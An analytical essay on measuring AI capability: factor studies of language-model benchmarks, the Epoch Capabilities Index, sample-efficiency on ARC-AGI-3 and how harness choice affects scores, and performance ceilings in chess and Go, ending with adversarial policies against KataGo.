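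A battery of ten such tests would therefore have a first principal component that captures about 64% of the variation, slightly more than in most human studies. Yet, on average, fewer than one of the 100 components contributes to all ten tests. If each test used only 40 components, the correlation between tests would be 0.4 and the first principal component would capture 46% of the variation, well within the human range.

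Researchers can't tell from the correlations alone whether Spearman or Thomson is right. Other explanations also fit, including one in which abilities start out separate but help one another grow, as when reading enlarges a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to intervene to improve an ability and see which test scores rise. If *g* is a single capacity, increasing it should improve every score, whereas in Thomson's account strengthening one component improves only the scores on tests that use it.

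### What a population can show about an individual

Both accounts concern differences between individuals. If everyone in a population scored the same on each test, there would be no correlations and no general factor, however capable they all were. If everyone gained 30 points on every test, the factor would not change. A general factor therefore does not show that any individual has one underlying capacity, or that anyone is highly capable.

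This conflicts with the usual meaning of AGI, which refers to a level of ability. Ilić and Gignac observe that psychometric general intelligence appears among people at every level. In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai proposed that AGI should likewise refer to positive correlations among AI systems' scores. Under that definition, a population of very weak systems could exhibit AGI, but a single system could not alone, however good it was.

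Factor studies find abilities on which people differ. Nearly every healthy adult can recognise a friend's voice or walk across a cluttered room, so these abilities contribute little to the factors, even though an AI system may lack them. A test battery based on human factor studies could therefore miss serious gaps in an AI system.

### Factor studies of language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme hypotheses. In the first, each benchmark measures a separate ability that is uncorrelated with the others, which the paper calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards. In the second, a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. The studies below all found substantial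 positive correlations between benchmarks, which rules out wholly separate abilities, but their results differ on how many factors are needed to explain them.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave a similar grouping.

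Ilić and Gignac reached a different result with a larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73. They had expected four separate abilities beneath a general one, but that statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and one smaller factor that combined knowledge and reading.

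This factor is probably strong partly because of which tests were used and how long they were. Nine of the 12 used questions from the same exam collection, and none tested spatial ability. Many were also very long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the usual human figure. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement (expertise gained from training).

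Finding one general factor doesn't necessarily contradict finding three correlated factors. Burnell and colleagues' factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a weaker general factor could sit above all three, as *g* does in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the results as conflicting and attributes them partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis needs a battery that covers most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists spent decades assembling one for people. No such battery exists for AI, so a study can miss abilities it doesn't test.

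Newer work has found even stronger factors in some batteries. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative task, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers removed the part of each score that a reasoning test with strings of letters could predict, so that kind of reasoning alone doesn't explain it. Other kinds of reasoning might, and larger or newer models might be better at all six kinds of task for reasons the test doesn't capture.

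Krakauer found that the first component captured 90% of the variance among 19 models that took the same five benchmarks. He also grouped models that took a four-benchmark battery by release date. The first component captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers improved models mainly by making them larger. It captured only 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models have become more specialised while their scores still rise together. The drop is weak evidence for this, because the earlier period has eight models and the later one has four. The variance among four models can spread over at most three components, so the first must capture at least a third of it, whatever the models can do.

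### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives each model one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. This is useful because models released years apart rarely have scores on the same benchmarks. Current benchmarks may be so hard that an early model scores close to zero, and a current model may get nearly everything right on an early benchmark.

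*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model at the same time. In its simplest form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. Suppose an old model scores 70% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one. Those two scores put the hard benchmark about 3.0 units above the easy one. If a new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 60%, it must be about 2.6 units more capable than the old model, and it should score about 97% on the easy benchmark. By linking many such pairs, Epoch can compare models that share no benchmark at all. In practice it also estimates how steeply scores rise on each benchmark.

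The units are a convention, like degrees of temperature. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains that Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 20-point gap has no meaning until one converts it back into expected scores, using curves that Epoch AI publishes.

The method assigns every model a single capability by design, so its output is no evidence that models have only one. A better check is whether the index predicts the scores that went into it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match. In the same post, the first principal component of the data captured about half the variance. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

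The second component was of borderline statistical significance, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, hence the joking name "Claudiness". A single index value doesn't show this difference, just as the average of 61 doesn't distinguish C from D.

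### One capacity or shared causes?

The table collects the main results. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors, together 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor, 65.6% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | First component, about half |
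| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | First component, 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 kinds of creative task | One factor, 81.5% |

A strong common factor could mean that models differ in one underlying capacity. It could also come from anything that improves many abilities at once, such as more computing power, more training data or a later release date.

Release date alone can produce a very high correlation between test scores. Suppose that mathematics and coding are unrelated abilities, but developers work on both. In the first year, four models score either 25 or 35 in each subject, with one model for each combination. Four new models follow the same pattern with scores of 45 and 55 in the second year, and four more with 65 and 75 in the third. Mathematics and coding scores are uncorrelated within each year, but their correlation across all 12 models is 0.91.

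Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its own database and warns about this effect. One set of scores runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Krakauer's general score also rises steadily with release date. He adds that developers train on overlapping internet text and work to improve their results on known benchmarks, which human test-takers mostly don't do.

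Model size is another candidate. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (a model's adjustable weights). All three factors in Burnell and colleagues' study also correlated with size, at 0.49 to 0.70 on a logarithmic scale.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the role of model size more directly. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions, including logic problems, sarcasm and the shapes drawn by computer code. The average correlation between groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once he removed the part of each score that size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the shared variation but leaves much of it unexplained.

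Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest of his five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. In his own model, which lets size influence every factor, the largest accounted for only 41%. But he also changed the scale of the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the way scores level off near 100%. When he changed the scale and left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the full model. So the dominant factor broke up because of the change of scale, not the addition of size. His evidence shows how sensitive the number of factors is to a technical choice, but it does little to show that the dominant factor is only size.

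Controlling for model size cannot settle whether the correlations reflect one general capacity. If larger models do better because they have more of such a capacity, removing the effect of size also removes much of it, so a fall in the correlations doesn't rule it out. Any correlations that remain are ambiguous too, because models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training data. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of the same few originals, which alone may make their results similar across many tests.

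An intervention would be more informative, as it would be for people. Epoch's post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. The early history of language models favours the deep world, because training on ordinary web text improved many language tasks that had needed specialised programs. The existence of Claudiness slightly favours the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

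Burnell and colleagues' data contain another hint that models have more than one capacity. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50), whereas a single capacity should not rise and fall at once. But the data compare 29 existing models, and the tuned ones may have differed from the others in many other ways. A proper experiment would be to train copies of one model on different subjects and measure which other subjects improve.

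As a further test, Epoch suggests writing a benchmark for something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't say what would be unusual for it.

Thomson's account fits language models at least as well as it fits people. Pretraining on huge amounts of text could give a model many separate facts and procedures, and a larger model could retain more of them. Every benchmark would draw on some of these, so scores would correlate even though no single component was general. The general factor would then predict performance well on new tests that draw on the same mixture, but poorly on tasks that depend on something missing from the training text.

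### Generality without intelligence

If the data can't show what lies behind the scores, researchers can set that question aside. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose treating generality as performance across many tasks, with no reference to intelligence. They define generality as a system's expected score on a task drawn at random from a stated distribution.

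Dhar and colleagues identify three assumptions behind tests of intelligence: that a system should handle many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that causes test scores (realism). They want to keep only generality. As evidence, they point out that models with higher scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle test, are not necessarily the ones users prefer on the comparison site LMArena.

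Dhar and colleagues illustrate the argument with three engineers, each of whom designs a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence", which Dhar and colleagues say no finite list of numbers can capture, because the three sports make incompatible demands. The third aims for good performance across all three sports and succeeds.

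The argument against a fixed set of tasks is convincing, since the robot meets a sport that its designer had ruled out. The argument against realism is weaker. Under the paper's formal definition, the hidden property can be a list of any length, and each sport can use it in its own way, so a list of three numbers, one for each sport, would satisfy the definition. The robots therefore provide no evidence against the idea of a single capacity, though this doesn't vindicate the idea.

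Dhar and colleagues also recognise the problem with averages. They argue that an evaluation should report how success changes with difficulty, and they adopt the measure of generality for a single agent from the previous section, though their own definition is an average. Their approach also still requires a choice of tasks, because someone has to specify the distribution. They offer a proof that testing on n tasks instead of one tightens the statistical guarantee about new tasks by a factor of roughly √n, so 100 tasks give a guarantee about ten times as tight. The proof applies only when the new tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it would not cover an office assistant that moved to a warehouse.

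Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, explain why data alone seldom settle this dispute. Realists, who think intelligence is one universal capacity, see steady improvement across benchmarks as progress towards it. Pluralists, who think there are many kinds with no common scale, see the same improvement as developers getting better at particular benchmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own difficulty. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, the word applies to every surviving species and explains nothing.

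Treating generality as multitask performance avoids that problem, but it does not explain why one system can do more tasks than another.

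## Learning experiments: sample-efficiency

A learning experiment measures how much experience a system needs to acquire an ability, whereas a battery of tests shows only what the system can do at one moment. The tester gives several learners the same new task and records how much experience each needs to reach a criterion, such as nine correct answers out of ten. Alternatively, the tester gives every learner the same amount of experience and compares their scores at the end.

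Testers have to control for what learners already know. They can look for a task that is new to everyone, match learners by their scores on a first attempt, or remove the features of the task that earlier knowledge helps with. They also need a rule for learners who give up. If someone never reaches the criterion, there is no count of the examples they needed, and averaging only the others makes the group look quicker than it was.

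### Do more intelligent people learn faster?

In 1946, the psychologist Herbert Woodrow reported that intelligence scores correlate only weakly with how much people gain from practice. Many people would expect the scores to predict these gains, because they think of quick learning as part of intelligence.

Part of the reason may be statistical. A gain is the difference between two scores, and each score contains some random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from such error. If scores vary equally before and after practice, the reliability of the gain is

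(R − r) / (1 − r),

where R is the average reliability of the two tests and r is the correlation between them. Two tests with a respectable reliability of 0.8 that correlate at 0.7 produce gains with a reliability of only 0.33. If true gains correlated with intelligence at 0.5, the measured correlation would then be about 0.29, even with a perfect intelligence test. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with a moderate relationship.

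Which of two people learns faster can also depend on the scale used to measure their gains. Suppose practice takes Ana from 80% correct to 90% and Ben from 40% to 60%. Ben has gained twice as many percentage points, but Ana has eliminated half of her errors and Ben only a third of his. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, they have improved equally, since Ana's odds have risen from 4:1 to 9:1 and Ben's from 2:3 to 3:2, both by a factor of 2.25.

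In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues avoided some of the problems with simple gains by modelling students' answers one practice exercise at a time. Their method estimates each student's starting level and learning rate separately, and expresses the rate in odds. Students differed a lot in where they started but improved at similar rates.

Students who learn at the same rate can need very different numbers of exercises to reach the same level. If each exercise raises the odds of a correct answer by 22%, a student who starts at 50% correct needs 7 exercises to reach 80%, and one who starts at 70% needs 3. A teacher who watched both would probably conclude that the second student learns twice as fast. On this evidence, some of what people call fast learning is the result of knowing more at the start.

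There are several ways to defend the common view. The students who started ahead may have learned faster from the lectures and reading that came before the exercises. If so, students differ in how fast they learn verbally, which a study of practice would miss. Students on the same course are also more alike than people in general. Practice software usually divides a subject into small skills and corrects each mistake, so it does for every student some of what a quick learner would otherwise do alone. And when a student has given few answers, statistical models of this kind pull the estimated learning rate towards the average, which can make students look more alike than they are.

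These replies limit the finding but do not overturn it. People do seem to learn at similar rates when their practice is well organised and includes feedback. The finding does not extend to people who have to discover what to practise, or to comparisons between people and machines, which differ much more in how they learn.

### People and programs at video games

OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play. A professional who practised eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate about 3.3 years of play, so the program used roughly 13,500 times as much.

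Researchers have used Atari games, simple home video games from the 1970s and 1980s, to make more careful comparisons. In 2017, Tsividis and colleagues compared people with programs that used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. People made large gains within minutes, while the programs needed many hours of play. Some later programs need much less play, partly because they learn to predict how the game will respond and can then use those predictions to plan or practise without playing the real game. This greatly improves their sample-efficiency when measured by real play alone, but the gain is smaller if the tester also counts the computing used for simulated play.

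People start an Atari game with a lot of prior knowledge. They expect ladders to be for climbing and keys to open things, and they see a patch of moving pixels as one object. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters by removing familiar cues from a game, for instance by disguising objects so that players could not recognise them. People took much longer to finish the game, even though its underlying structure was the same.

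The experiment shows that the human advantage in the original game came partly from priors. The players still had other priors, such as the expectation that a key press will have a regular effect, so the experiment can't show whether people without any priors would still learn faster than a program. It also isn't obvious that a fair test should remove every prior. A newborn has few of these expectations and cannot play the game at all, so a tester who keeps removing priors will at some point no longer be testing the kind of learner people want to know about.

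### Children, pretraining and evolution

A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears 73 million words in ten years. A language model pretrained on ten trillion words is trained on about 137,000 times as many. These round numbers are illustrative, but no plausible adjustment for more talkative families would close the gap.

The comparison leaves out some of the child's experience, such as seeing a dog when someone says "dog", pointing at it, and getting an answer when she asks its name. The model also learns far more subjects than a ten-year-old knows, so some of its training text covers topics like medicine and tax law. BabyLM, a research competition, reduces this second difference by limiting entrants to roughly the amount of text a child might hear. A strong result under that limit would be evidence that language can be learned from little text without a human brain, whereas the fluency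 of an ordinary large model is not evidence either way.

Some researchers reply that evolution had already shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. They compare pretraining with evolution, and a model's later learning from its input with what a person learns in a lifetime. On this view, the ten trillion words helped produce the learner, and the count of examples it needs should start when someone gives the finished model a task.

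One objection is that evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, which comes to at most 750 megabytes, while ten trillion words of English take up about 60 million megabytes. The genome also contains no French vocabulary or chess openings, so people must learn these after birth, whereas a model's pretraining data may include them.

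This objection is good evidence that a newborn knows much less than a pretrained model. It doesn't show how much trial and error it took to produce the newborn, since a long search can result in a short genome. Chollet's formula counts what a learner already contains, not how it got there. By that standard, the contents of the genome count as the child's prior knowledge, however old the species is, and what the weights contain about the task counts as the model's.

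Which count to use depends on the forecast. Forecasters can ignore the amount of pretraining when predicting whether an existing model can learn a new board game, because that training is already done. But the 137,000-fold difference matters a lot for predicting whether developers can train a model for a trade with few written records, since that depends on how much text or practice the training takes.

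### From puzzles to unfamiliar games

ARC Prize designs its tests to make the priors of people and machines as similar as possible. According to its *ARC-AGI Series*, the tests rely only on "core knowledge", meaning abilities that people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. One example is seeing a scene as a set of lasting objects.

In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Both versions fix the amount of experience at a handful of examples per puzzle and count how many puzzles the test-taker solves.

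The third version, released in March 2026, measures how much experience the player uses. It has 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. The designers excluded numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also avoided games that were too similar, which they checked by asking whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

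Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. For each level an AI completes, its score is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions it took and h is a human baseline for the same level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. ARC Prize limits h/a to 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result, and in its official runs it stops an AI that has used five times the human number. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a player who matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

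When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July 2026. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by then. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

These percentages are not proportional to efficiency, because the scoring squares it. An AI would score 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, and roughly the same if it played most levels perfectly and never finished the others. Most of the evidence points towards the second pattern. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had instead expected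 models to solve games but need many more actions.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%. This score came from the same model with a different harness, the software that passes each picture of the game to the model, returns the model's action to the game and controls what the model can remember.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each action, it keeps the model's visible reply, where the model can write notes to itself, but discards the private reasoning behind it. OpenAI found in July that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 pictures. A person under these rules would forget, after every key press, whatever they had not written down.

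The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the developer designed for the model. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Neither feature contains advice about the games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
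| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no private reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. In the standard harness, more reasoning mostly helps, but Astra did better with none than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

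The headline comparison after Astra's launch set its 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which TNW criticises because the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Sol still scored far lower than Astra when OpenAI gave it the same two memory features. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Astra scored close to 100% on the private games, which are harder. Memory alone therefore can't account for Astra's result.

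Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the better measure of Astra's sample-efficiency depends on whether Astra is being compared with other models or with people. The standard harness is the same for all models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. For comparisons with people, the adapter seems fairer, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model may score low in the standard harness only because it takes poor notes. Since September, ARC Prize has said it will report both scores.

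When a harness contains knowledge of the games, the people who wrote it did much of the learning, and their experience doesn't appear in the count of actions. Researchers at Duke University built such a harness around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. ARC Prize also built a harness with as much human insight as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% for that harness on the public games.

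### What the human baseline measures

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games because it accepted a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it. The average tester would score much lower, at 48% on the public games, according to OpenAI's estimate from the published records. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring would put the average well below 100% anyway, because people who get stuck on a level score nothing for it.

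The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If only three out of ten people finish a hard level, the baseline comes from the second most efficient of them, so "human level" there means the level of a good player. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

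This is strong evidence that Astra needs few actions in games of this kind, but an action count measures more than learning, though *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report by the same organisation, treats action efficiency as equivalent to learning efficiency. Suppose a level takes 40 actions for someone who already knows the rules, and two people each take 70. One might spend 30 actions discovering the rules and then play perfectly. The other might discover the rules in 10 actions and waste 20 on an indirect route. They learned at different speeds but have the same score. The ARC Prize Foundation estimated the smallest number of actions needed for each game, so a tester could subtract it from the total to get closer to the number of actions spent learning, although the result would still include actions wasted on an indirect route.

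The human testers and Astra also had different reasons to limit their actions. The testers received a fixed fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. This gave them a reason to play quickly but none to save key presses, and pressing a key is often the quickest way to find out what it does. Astra didn't know the scoring rule either, but it could consider many possible moves before making one, since the test doesn't count reasoning as an action.

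Astra used actions more efficiently than people, but its reasoning made it much more expensive. The maximum-effort run with the adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Saving actions is worth a lot of computing for a robot that might break something or a doctor choosing tests for a patient, but it may not be in a cheap simulation.

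### Practice on related games

A low action count could come from fast learning or from earlier practice on similar games. Unlike Chollet's formula, the ARC-AGI-3 score has no term for priors, so its accuracy as a measure of learning depends on how unfamiliar the designers made the games.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that practice on similar puzzles undermined the two earlier versions. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a new one is unlikely to be very different from all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* cites evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours by numbers, and the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the test. The model had evidently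 seen material about ARC in training. This doesn't show how much the material helped, or that Google included it on purpose.

Simple memorisation is unlikely to explain Astra's scores, because the games used to produce them are private and were designed to work differently from the public ones. ARC Prize reports that a competitor in its 2026 contest found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones, which suggests that separating the two sets has some effect.

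Practice can help without supplying any answers. Someone who has played hundreds of small puzzle games knows to try each key once, watch for a counter at the edge of the screen, and expect the second level to add something to the first. A model trained on thousands of invented games could acquire the same habits. The habits themselves are not an unfair advantage, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games too. But a model may have had far more practice, and outsiders cannot check how much it has had.

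If Astra did have such practice, its score would show that it can use general gaming experience to learn a new game in few actions. That would still be a real ability, which models lacked in March, but it would be weaker evidence about learning in a laboratory or a law office, where different habits are useful. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

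To separate the two explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on zero, a thousand and a million invented games, then test every copy on the private games and on an unfamiliar task of another kind, such as operating a strange machine. If practice improved only the game scores, it would have supplied a prior for games. If performance on the other task improved too, practice would have made the model a better learner more generally.

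### Learning that lasts

Astra learns an ARC-AGI-3 game entirely in context, so everything it has discovered is in the record that the harness keeps. The choice of harness changes the score so much because a harness that deletes the record also deletes what the model has learned.

Other systems change their weights during the test. In test-time training, a system trains briefly on a puzzle's examples, often with variations of them, before it answers. This technique helped the best entry in a 2024 competition score 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and a small model that used it won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with 24%. In a trial of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, the winner was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on the trial's hidden games, but it searched widely for a winning combination, which takes many actions.

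A model can learn very efficiently in context and still learn inefficiently when its weights are updated. Astra needs a few dozen actions to learn the rules of a game, but we can infer little from this about how much data OpenAI would need to teach it something permanently. The reverse is also possible, as in a program that learns slowly but keeps everything it learns.

For people, the two are harder to separate, because the brain retains some of what it learns without deliberate retraining. A person who comes back to one of the games a week later will probably need fewer actions than the first time, but Astra will need about as many unless someone has saved its notes or trained it on the earlier game. First attempts alone can't reveal this difference. To measure it, a tester would have to bring every player back, give them a new game that shares some rules with an old one, and see how many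 fewer actions they need.

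## Records of contests and hard problems: the ceiling of performance

Nobody can observe a ceiling directly, because a record shows only the best level a learner has reached so far, which more practice or a new method may raise. The most useful evidence comes from contests people have tried to win for decades and from problems so hard that even the best solvers fail at many of them.

The best level reached so far can be well below the ceiling, as it was for KataGo, a free program for the board game Go. Its main neural networks had trained for years when its developers released a version with several months of extra training on small 9×9 boards. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, this version was much stronger on that board than the main networks. But KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that this version will no longer judge other board sizes accurately.

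A test's maximum score can also be mistaken for the limit of the learner's ability. A child who can spell 2,000 words and one who can spell 20,000 both get full marks on a 20-word spelling test. If the teacher's answer sheet has two mistakes, a perfect speller gets 18, and the class may seem to have stopped improving at 90%.

### Limits set by the task or the clock

Even when performance really has stopped improving, the cause may be the task. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, and a child can learn it, so no machine can have a higher ceiling. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in draughts also ends in a draw. Go is much harder to solve. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) lists earlier solutions for most boards of up to 30 points, but a standard board has 361, so nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play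 on the full board. Researchers can measure the distance in small parts of the game. Husna and Müller (2025), for instance, compare the program KataGo with perfect play on endgame puzzles.

In forecasting, the limit comes from chance. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of q, its true probability is p, and the penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The average penalty is

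(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's own error, and the second is noise. If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21 and one who always says 0.6 has 0.22, so the second forecaster has almost no room to improve. But p depends on what the forecaster can know. If new information shows which seven events out of ten will happen, the noise disappears and the best possible penalty falls to zero.

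The time allowed is a third kind of limit on performance. Before each move, KataGo can search through possible continuations in steps called visits. With no search, its strongest network of 2022 played at about the level of a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, the same network, without further training, was much stronger than the best humans.

### Chess and Go

Chess players have used Elo ratings for decades. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the expected share of the points is

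1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76%, and one with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 91%. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2,785 in 1972, Garry Kasparov's at 2,851 in 1999 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2,882 in 2014. The highest human rating rose by only 97 points in those 42 years, despite better training and far more professional players. Because ratings compare players of the same period, some of this rise may reflect changes in the rating pool.

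Computers have gone well past this level. Rating lists for chess programs now put the best above 3,500. Stockfish, one of the strongest, beats any human even on old or cheap hardware, and it still improves with each version. Taken literally, a lead of 618 rating points over Carlsen's peak means a program would score 97% of the available points against him at his best. But programs play almost entirely against one another, so their ratings aren't on quite the same scale as human ones. KataGo's developers similarly warn that its ratings may be slightly too high because its networks play only each other.

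The task may also make progress near the top hard to see. If a stronger program wins 2 games out of 100 against a weaker one and draws the rest, it scores 51% of the points and leads by only 7 Elo points. This could mean that the programs are almost equally good, or that the weaker one already plays well enough to draw against nearly any opponent.

In Go, programs overtook people within a few years. In 2012, the program Zen needed a head start of four stones to beat the former champion Takemiya Masaki. AlphaGo beat a professional without a head start in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. That version had learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, and it was still improving weeks later.

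AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Self-play allowed a higher ceiling because the program no longer depended on examples from players weaker than it could become, and it always had an opponent of its own strength. But it needed about 44 million games for chess, roughly 300 times as many as a person would play in 40 years at ten games a day. KataGo's volunteers had generated nearly 60 million training games by April 2024.

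With this much experience, a learning curve can look flat even though the program is still improving. A contributor to the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* recommends plotting ratings against the logarithm of the amount of data. Suppose a program gains 100 rating points each time its experience doubles. It gains 100 points between 1 and 2 million games but only about 3 between 50 and 51 million. On a graph with a linear scale, it would seem to have reached its ceiling, although the next doubling would bring another 100.

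A new network design can also help. In 2026, KataGo's developers prepared to move its self-play to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger results with the same amount of search.

### How weak players beat a superhuman program

KataGo plays Go at a very high level but had a surprising weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. The first program tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could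 no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

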